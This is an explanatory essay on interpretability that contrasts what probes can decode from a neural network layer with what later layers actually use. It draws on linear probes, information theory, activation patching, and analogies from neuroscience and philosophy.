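# What a Neural Network Layer Encodes: What Probes Can Decode and What Later Layers Use

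## Layers, probes and three meanings of "encodes"

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. The numbers a layer holds while the network processes a particular input are its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, want to know what those numbers represent. For example, they might ask whether some layer of an image classifier represents a lion in the picture, or whether some layer of a language model represents the city a sentence is about. They usually say that a layer "encodes" such information, so a paper might report that layer 12 encodes the city.

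The verb "encodes" conflates two findings. The city may be *decodable*, meaning that a researcher could work out from the activation which city it is. Or the city may be *used*, meaning that if the activation had held a different city, the rest of the network would have changed its output accordingly. A layer can hold decodable information that no later layer uses, and people disagree about whether the layer then encodes it.

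### Inside a transformer

Much of the argument concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a paper about teaching interpretability methods to non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors pass through the layers, and a final "unembedding" step turns each token's final vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

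What makes transformers convenient to study is that a layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream, and they describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer reads by computing something from the stream, and writes by adding the result back in. After n layers, the stream at a token is therefore a plain sum:

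hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and A and M are what the two halves of each layer, attention and MLP, added along the way. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which interpretability researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.)

Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model can predict "Paris" at "in" only if attention has carried information about "Tower" there.

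The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function σ. A common choice of σ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the output of σ.

Each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, so it can't access most of what the stream holds. Researchers can work out these subspaces from the weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, but deletion isn't guaranteed. Information that layer 3 wrote and layer 4 read can therefore still be in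 the stream at layer 30, even if no later layer reads it.

### Cutting the network in two

Cutting a network at a layer divides it into two parts. The upstream part, U, turns an input x into the activation h = U(x), and the downstream part, D, turns h into the output y = D(h). In a transformer, the cut goes through the residual streams of all the tokens. The heads, neurons and output layer in D that take h as input are called the readers of h.

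The information h contains about the input depends only on U, so replacing D with random numbers would not change it. Whether the network uses that information depends on D. A method that examines only inputs and activations therefore cannot prove use, however accurate it is. It may still provide a decent hint, because training adjusts U and D together, and U often computes what D uses.

The standard tools differ in which half of the network they involve. The linear probe needs only U. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a network and trained a separate classifier on the activation h at each layer. Each classifier was softmax(Wh + b), which computes a weighted sum for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. They compared probes to thermometers, since a probe measures the network without influencing it.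 Suppose a researcher collects layer-12 activations for a thousand sentences, half about Paris and half about Rome, and trains a probe on most of them. If the probe then gets 95% of the remaining sentences right, a linear probe can decode the city at layer 12.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called "features", from a very large dictionary. An activation of 4,000 numbers might be rewritten using 50 active features from a dictionary of 32,000, and one of the 50 might be active whenever the text mentions Paris. A researcher discovers this by looking at the inputs on which the feature is strongest. The standard training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but does not include D. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from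 the Inside*, that many of the extracted features may be non-causal.

Ablation does involve D. The researcher removes something from the activation, runs the rest of the network, and sees what changes. They can remove a whole head by setting its output to zero or to its average, or remove a single direction w by replacing h with h − (h·w / w·w)w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

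Activation patching replaces an activation with one saved from another run, instead of removing it as ablation does. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They ran it on a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saved the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower", and substituted it at the same layer while the model processed the Colosseum sentence. The model then answered "Paris". When they decoded the same activation with the model's own unembedding step, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the top decoded token differed from the answer the activation produced.

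*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't identifies which activations are sufficient to restore it, while patching the other way identifies which are necessary for it. The interchange intervention is a stricter test. It swaps only the part of an activation thought to carry one variable, then checks whether the output changes in the specific way expected from changing that variable.

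### A network small enough to check by hand

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network with hidden values that a probe can decode but the output doesn't use. The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its hidden layer has three units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network multiplies these by output weights of 0, 1 and 0, and adds the results.

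When the input is (2, 5, 4), the hidden units hold 7, 11 and 4, and the output is 0×7 + 1×11 + 0×4 = 11, which is correct. A probe can decode i + j without error on every input just by copying the first unit, and it can decode k the same way from the third.

Now run the network on a different input, (6, 3, 1), where the units hold 9, 10 and 1, and patch those values into the original run one at a time:

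| Unit | Value on (2, 5, 4) | Value patched in from (6, 3, 1) | Output after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + j | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| i + j + k | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| k | 4 | 1 | 11 |

Only the i + j + k unit affects the output. Setting the i + j unit to a million still leaves the output at 11. The i + j and k units are called causally inert.

The output depends on the value of i + j in the input, since raising i by one raises the output by one. But that dependence runs entirely through the i + j + k unit, and the unit dedicated to i + j has no effect on the output. Watching the network run would not reveal this. If the inputs are independent random digits, the i + j unit has a correlation of about 0.82 with the output and the k unit about 0.58, so both units appear to contribute. Finding out that they don't requires changing the units or checking the output weights, where theirs are zero.

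Geiger and colleagues chose the weights in this example by hand instead of training the network. The example therefore proves that a probe can perfectly decode information that the network doesn't use, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, states the general proposition that a readout can recover some state from a representation even though setting that state to any value leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

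### Information, format and use

Whether the i + j unit encodes i + j depends on what "encodes" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the most careful account of the options. It discusses the word "representation", which raises the same problem, and distinguishes three levels at which researchers use it.

At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. This standard is so broad that, as Baker and colleagues note, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

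Level 2 also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that some later process could plausibly read. Information can meet one of these conditions without the other. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode but no help. The raw output of the retina contains what an animal needs to identify an object, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. The typical Level 2 test is to fit a linear probe, on the assumption that if a weighted sum can extract the information, the next layer can too.

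The toy network shows why format is separate from information. The value of the i + j + k unit determines whether the sum is odd (11 is odd, 10 is even), so at Level 1 nothing is missing. But a linear probe on that unit can only set a threshold and guess "odd" on one side of it, and the best threshold gets about 54% right on random digits. A more expressive probe could score 100%.

Alain and Bengio made the same point with a picture of a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as the raw digits of the image file. The digits contain more information, but only the photograph would help someone escape the lion in time. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each layer computes its activation from the layer before, so information about the input can't increase as it moves through the network. Yet the error rate of their probes fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31%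 after the last block of layers, because the information had become easier to read.

Noise can also make a state fail Level 2 even though it passes Level 1. If a unit agrees with a yes-or-no property 60% of the time, and yes and no are equally common, the unit carries roughly 0.03 bits of information about the property, and no readout of it can get the error below 40%.

Level 3 requires actual use, meaning that the state has to affect what happens downstream. In Baker and colleagues' example, a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction of some of the dots, but at Level 3 only the states that contribute to the judgement count.

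In the toy network, the i + j unit passes Levels 1 and 2 with perfect scores but fails Level 3. The i + j + k unit passes all three.

Baker and colleagues write that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct" than the earlier ones, because each suits different research and each misses something. Level 1 doesn't allow for a state that misrepresents the world. Level 2 leaves the choice of decoder to the researcher. Level 3 excludes, for instance, a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will only understand later. Still, when Baker and colleagues ran an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some attendees placed themselves at a higher level in how they think than in what they publish, and none did the reverse. That fits with Level 3 evidence being harder to get, but the poll is weak evidence because it consisted of a few stickers on a poster.

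Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies models that choose actions. It distinguishes between decodability on familiar data, decodability that survives deliberate changes to the input, and steerability, which is whether the model uses the signal in its decisions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has six levels of claim, starting with "statistically encoded".

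There is fair agreement on the distinctions, but much less on which of them "encodes" should refer to. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* applies "encoding" at Level 1, to any nonzero amount of information. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the conclusions that a probe can properly support, which is roughly Level 2, but they also say that a complicated probe may show only that a property can be computed from an activation, not that it is encoded there "in any meaningful sense". Geiger and colleagues argue in their main text that a representation's causal properties should establish what it encodes, which is Level 3. But in the appendix with the toy network, they write that the inert unit "perfectly encodes" i + j. Nobody disputes the numbers in that network, but it is still an open question whether "encodes" is the right word for that unit.

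## The case for judging a layer by what can be decoded

The simplest reason to say that the i + j unit encodes i + j is that its value is i + j, whatever output weight the network gives it. On this view, a layer encodes whatever a suitable decoder can recover from it, and whether a later layer uses that information is a fact about the later layer.

A network can't use information that its activations don't hold, so even researchers who ask for more than decodability start with it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three criteria for representation. The first is that the activations carry information about the property, and the other two concern use and the possibility of error.

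### A probe's loss as a lower bound

Information theory gives the view a precise form. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is best understood as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that an activation R provides about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If the property is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip, H(T) is 1 bit.

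Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that would take the true probability p(t | r) of every answer given every activation. A probe supplies an approximation, q(t | r). Its cross-entropy loss, which is what its training minimises, is the average of −log₂ q(t | r). Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), the loss splits into two parts:

loss = H(T | R) + average of log₂(p/q)

The second part is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss can't fall below H(T | R). Therefore:

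I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

For English part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), Pimentel and colleagues estimate H(T) at 3.61 bits. They trained a probe on the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and its loss on fresh text was 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore hold at least about 3.38 of the 3.61 bits. A better probe might raise that estimate, but apart from sampling error, no probe can raise it above the true value.

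Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can get, however complicated. Many worry that a powerful probe "just learns the task" instead of revealing what the layer encodes. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. The probe's only input is the activation, so if it is consistently right on new examples, the information must have come from the activation.

### Why the raw input wins

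The trouble with mutual information is that it gives the network no credit. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, and the data-processing inequality says that computing on something can't add information about anything else:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

So the raw sentence contains at least as much information about its own grammar as any layer does. Pimentel and colleagues show that the amounts are equal if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, because one could then in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. That is a mild assumption about vectors of real numbers. The same proof would cover a network with random weights, as long as it also kept sentences distinct.

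Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In six of eleven languages, their estimate of part-of-speech information was at least as high for fastText as for BERT. BERT's activations can't contain less of this information than fastText's vectors, because they also determine which word is present. BERT's lower estimates came from imperfect probes trained on limited data, so they reflect how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network, and they urged the field to define "ease of extraction" instead.

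### Information that a given decoder can use

A definition had appeared a couple of months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but that is no help to someone who can't break the code. Their repair is to name the decoders that are allowed, a family V, and to measure only what the best member of V can get:

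H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that any member of V can achieve without using x. If V contains every possible function, this "V-information" is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with fixed Gaussian noise, it reduces to R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the total variance. Researchers who fit linear probes have therefore been measuring V-information.

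V-information can grow as a network processes its input. Similarly, decrypting an enemy's message makes much more of its information about the enemy's plans usable to a human reader, without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to auditing datasets, points out that this growth doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information more usable.

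In the smallest example, a layer holds two bits, a and b, each an independent coin flip, and the property is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The property has 1 bit of entropy, and a and b determine it, so the mutual information between the layer and the property is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability that the answer is 1. The score should be low for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the two scores in each pair add up to the same total, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. Lowering the total for the first pair therefore lowers it equally for the second. Because the loss is convex, it is lowest when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero and the probe gives a probability of 50% for every input. The loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the activation, so the usable information is zero.

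(This depends on scoring probabilities. A bare threshold can get three of the four cases right, which is 75% accuracy, so a researcher who reports accuracy could reach a different verdict on the same layer.)

Now let the next layer add one neuron, which computes max(0, a + b − 1):

| a | b | Exclusive-or | Neuron | a + b − 2 × neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
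| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum that matches the exclusive-or in every row. For a linear probe, the usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information has stayed at 1 bit. Alain and Bengio's probes detected this kind of change in ResNet-50.

Whether "encodes" refers to total or usable information is still a matter of habit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it for total information when it describes a representation that "encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form" and has little usable information about Y.

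### Why the decoder is usually linear

Researchers usually choose linear probes because neurons, attention heads and the unembedding step all start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. If a weighted sum can extract the city from layer 12, a single neuron in layer 13 could do it too.

As the two-bit example shows, this is only a proxy. The neuron in the table reads a and b directly, and its output makes the exclusive-or available to the following layer, even though a linear probe on the original layer could not decode it. Attention heads are also nonlinear, since they multiply weighted sums from two tokens together. The proxy can also be too generous, because a linear probe draws on all of the stream's thousands of dimensions, while a head reads only a small subspace of them.

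Researchers can handle this by training both a simple decoder and a flexible one. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, recommend this to neuroscientists, who face the same choice when they decode movements or locations from recorded brain cells. A flexible decoder is good for measuring how much information a group of cells carries. A simple decoder tests a hypothesis about the form of that information, and if it does much worse than the flexible one, the hypothesis is probably missing something important.

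### Probes that learn the task themselves

Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information. This holds for mutual information, but not once ease of extraction matters, because a strong probe can compute things that the network has not computed. Suppose a layer encodes only the identity of the current word. A large enough probe could memorise each word's part of speech and reach high accuracy, although the layer contains no grammar in any useful form.

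Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same tag wherever the word appears, and trained the probe to predict those tags. Random tags have no grammar behind them, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018, they found:

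| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real task and far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to decode from the first.

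Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and that a lookup table with no trained parameters would be close to ideal for the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe tested, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

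Researchers still use this kind of control, but now fit it to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier positions in the model's reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

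Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's effort directly. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that data, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, where a label that the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If a simple rule connects activations to labels, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits, whereas labels for new words keep taking many bits if the probe has to memorise each word separately.

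Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones where accuracy fails to. At ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Accuracy at that layer was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also helps with the worry about random networks. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's weights above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy in the first layer dropped only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while description length rose from 192 kilobits to 294.

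A probe can pass all of these tests and still track the wrong property if two properties occurred together in the data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* trains a linear probe on π₀.₅, a model that controls a robot, to predict how much of the current task remains. The probe reached an R² of 0.95 on familiar data. The experimenters then kept the images the same and changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. A robot halfway through moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed, probably because it was responding to the images alone.

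The paper calls a property strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after a change like this. The original probe failed. A second probe, trained partly on swapped instructions and applied to a later layer, did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was 0.33. This result is weaker than the definition requires, because the second probe had been trained on swaps. It still suggests that the layer holds some information about progress on the task as instructed, but much less than 0.95 implied.

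### Decoders that write text

All the probes so far test for something a researcher chose in advance. In May 2026 Anthropic published a decoder that doesn't require that choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first takes an activation in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the versions in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variance.

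When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text decoded at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the second line then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers edited the decoded text to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from it and added the difference to the model's own activation, the rhyme changed in about half of the attempts.

The decoder family V is now an entire language model, so the risk that the decoder works out the answer itself, instead of reading it from the activation, is greater than with any ordinary probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the text-writing model could infer things that the activation doesn't encode, and they found that it makes false claims about the input at a substantial rate, more often about details than about themes. Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026),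 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify the right activation and still describe it wrongly, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) returns to the older standard and counts content as decodable only if a freshly trained linear probe can read it.

Another common objection is that such a decoder may only be guessing at the text around the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has relevant evidence from models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. A decoder built for the original models, and not adjusted for these, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. It can't have copied the word, since the models never said it, but it might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

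### What the view offers, and who picks the decoder

The main practical advantage of this view is that researchers don't have to choose a behaviour first, because what can be decoded from a layer doesn't depend on the output that follows. A test of use has to measure some output, and a layer that seems unused on one task may matter on another. For example, the i + j unit is useless for the sum of three digits, but a new output layer attached to the network could use it immediately.

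The claim that a property can be decoded from a layer is also easy to disprove if it is false. A researcher runs the network once on each input, saves the activations and fits a probe, often in minutes. When a probe fails, mutual information may still be high, because the probe gives only a lower bound. V-information can be estimated more reliably. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family V is simple enough, an estimate from a moderate sample will be close to the true value. So if a linear probe has plenty of data and still gains nothing, that is strong evidence that the property is not linearly decodable.

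One drawback is that decodability rarely singles out what a state is about. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface, so on the information-only view it represents all of them.

The more common objection is that the researcher's choice of decoder determines the answer. The layer with two bits holds either all the information about their exclusive-or or none of it, depending on whether the decoders in V have one extra neuron. It seems odd for a fact about the network to depend on the researcher's tools.

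Defenders can reply that the network narrows the choice of probe. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should measure how much information a particular component could use, and so should have the same architecture as that component. The exclusive-or then counts as decodable if the next component is an MLP, because the probe would be an MLP of the same size, but not if the next component is a single weighted sum. This is a good answer for small components, but the original problem returns for very expressive ones, because a probe with the same architecture as the rest of a large network may be able to extract nearly everything the input contained.

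A probe with the same architecture as the later layers can also have different weights. In the toy adding network, the output layer takes one weighted sum of three units and ignores the i + j unit. A probe of the same form can put all its weight on that unit.

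## The case for judging a layer by what later layers use

The rest of the network is already a decoder with the right architecture and weights. On the second view, a layer encodes whatever the later layers use from it. Researchers don't have to choose a family of probes, because training has already determined how the later layers use the activation. The i + j unit in the toy network therefore encodes nothing for the output layer, no matter how easily a probe can decode it.

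The main attraction of judging a layer by what later layers use is that it suits the usual reason for talking about representation, which is to explain something a model did. If BERT gets a verb right "because it represents the subject as singular", then without that representation it should have got the verb wrong, or at least given the correct form a lower probability. Information that later layers don't use can't support such an explanation, because removing it wouldn't change the output.

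### Signals and their receivers

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain scans. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver. They argue that most brain imaging studies implicitly treat the experimenter as the receiver, when the receiver that matters for understanding how the brain works is the rest of the cortex. In these studies, a scientist records a pattern of activity in a brain area, works out from it what the person was looking at, and concludes that the area represents what the person saw.

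They illustrate this with a thermostat, in which a gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater runs whenever current flows. In another, each burst of current toggles the heater on or off. In a third, only the precise timing of the pulses matters. Someone with a meter on the wire can't tell from the current alone what it means, because that depends on how the heater responds. On this account, information has to be a "difference that makes a difference to a receiver".

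The same goes for a neuron that fires vigorously whenever an object appears. If its firing rate never affects anything else in the brain, the rate is not part of the brain's code for the object, even though an observer could use it to detect the object perfectly. Other cells might respond to the timing of the spikes instead.

The primary visual cortex, V1, sends signals to a neighbouring area, V2, and each part of V2 receives input from only a small patch of V1. A decoder trained on brain scans often pools signals from all of V1, so it may combine signals that no single part of V2 receives together. Similarly, a linear probe can combine directions that no single attention head reads together.

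V1, an area of the visual cortex, contains a map of the retina, in which neighbouring points on the retina activate neighbouring cells. An observer can therefore tell where an object is from where the activity is. But it isn't obvious how the brain areas that receive signals from those cells could detect that two cells are side by side. de-Wit and colleagues cite a brain-damaged patient, DF, whose V1 still has such a map but who is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to each other. DF's case shows that a readable map isn't enough for spatial judgement. Healthy brains may still use the map, since DF's damage could be in the areas that normally use it.

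### What brain decoders pick up

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the disputed inference, which they call the "decoder's dictum", that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

The best argument for it is the one usually given for linear probes. Neurons also take weighted sums, so the brain could recover whatever a linear classifier recovers. Ritchie and colleagues reply that this similarity does not limit what information the classifier picks up. Linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they use any difference between the experimental conditions, including differences the brain ignores.

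Decoding can point to the wrong brain area. In one fMRI study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Decoding can also miss information that an area represents. Single-cell recordings in monkeys show that certain face-sensitive areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but decoders using fMRI scans of those areas could not recover the face's identity.

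Not all of this carries over to artificial networks. An fMRI scan combines the signals of tens of thousands of neurons in each small block of brain, which explains some of the odd results, whereas a probe gets the exact activation. But a probe, like a decoder trained on brain scans, can still rely on information that later processing doesn't use, because its training takes no account of the later layers' weights.

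Researchers can narrow down which decodable patterns the brain uses by checking whether a pattern is related to the subject's behavior. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people who were sorting shapes into categories. They could decode the category from both the retinotopic cortex (early visual areas that map the visual field) and the lateral occipital cortex. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the lateral occipital cortex. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some decodable patterns.

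This is better evidence than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. If people's errors arise at a later stage than the retinotopic cortex, its pattern would look the same on right and wrong trials even if later regions depend on it completely. Ritchie and colleagues raise the opposite problem. A region can hold information in a format that the rest of the brain doesn't use, and that information can still track behaviour because it correlates with information the brain does use. They would prefer researchers to use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the layout of the activity. For example, people categorise an object faster when its pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary. Researchers who work on artificial networks can test use more directly, by overwriting the activation and observing the effect.

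### Content that depends on the consumer

Some philosophical theories of content also consider how a state is used. Ruth Millikan's, which she has developed since 1984, emphasises the consumer of a representation, the part of the system that uses it. On such a theory, an alarm call can mean that a predator is near because the animals that hear it run for cover, which only helps them when there is a predator. Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) ties content to success. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property when it correlates with the property and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

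Theories like these allow for mistakes. An alarm call set off by a falling branch still means "predator", so it is false. Mistakes are hard to explain by information alone, as Baker and colleagues show with the example of two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image. Their visual states carry equally good information about where things are, yet the one with the glasses reaches left for an object on the right. The error appears only when we consider how the rest of the system uses the state.

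### Harding's test of use

Harding turned these ideas into criteria that a researcher could test on a language model. A layer's activations must carry information about a property, the model must use this information to perform some task, and an activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete theory.

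A successful probe meets the first criterion. For the second, Harding asks what would happen if someone reduced the information about the property that later layers decode from an activation h, and left everything else in h unchanged. If the model uses that information, its output should get worse.

Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, because they don't contain a labelled part that outputs "singular" or "plural". Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the later layers. She considers the set of all plausible proxies, meaning probes that could resemble what the later layers do, and suggests two provisional rules for membership. A proxy should be linear, and no smaller probe of the same type in the set should do as well.

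A change a to the activation then satisfies her *ablate* condition if it makes every successful proxy g less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is the entropy of the proxy's answer. It is about 0.08 bits when the proxy gives "singular" a probability of 99%, and 1 bit when the probability is 50%. The condition covers every proxy because blurring the property for a single probe might leave another direction that later layers could still read it from. The output would then stay the same, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

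Her *control* condition covers the rest of the activation. For every other property Y, the proxies for Y should give nearly the same answers before and after the change, which she measures with KL divergence:

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

If a change meets both conditions and the output gets worse "in an expected way", the model uses the property on that input.

In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". It correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". One hypothesis is that BERT represents the number of each noun (one man, several children) and the grammatical structure that makes "man" the subject. A researcher blurs the information about number and predicts that BERT will now give the two verbs about the same probability, and it does.

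The even split may not be a success if the change also scrambled the structure, so that a probe for structure now returns nonsense. The lost structure could explain the split by itself, because BERT would lack the information needed to identify which noun does the waving. To check for this, the control condition requires the researcher to run the structure probe too, and to discard the result if the probe's output has changed.

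The phrase "in an expected way" rules out another kind of false positive, a point Harding credits to a referee. Suppose a model that continues "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change moves them to 50% each, the model no longer distinguishes singular from plural. If it instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may well be worse, but the model still strongly favors a singular verb, so the change must have damaged something else. Similarly, if the change disrupts sentences where number doesn't affect the right answer, it probably altered more than the researcher intended.

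The third criterion has a similar test, in which the researcher changes the activation to encode the correct value of a property. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They change the activation until the proxies indicate "noun", while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

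Harding describes all of this as an ideal that real experiments approximate. She suggests training several plausible proxies and treating them as a sample, since nobody can train them all. Researchers also can't list every other property, so they should control for those that appear in a rival explanation.

Sometimes it is impossible, even in theory, to remove one property without affecting others. In the toy adding network, any two of i + j, k and the total determine the third, so no change can prevent every linear probe from accurately decoding i + j while leaving k and the total intact. Harding accepts that when properties are inseparable, there may be no fact about which of them a layer represents.

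### The strict version, written out

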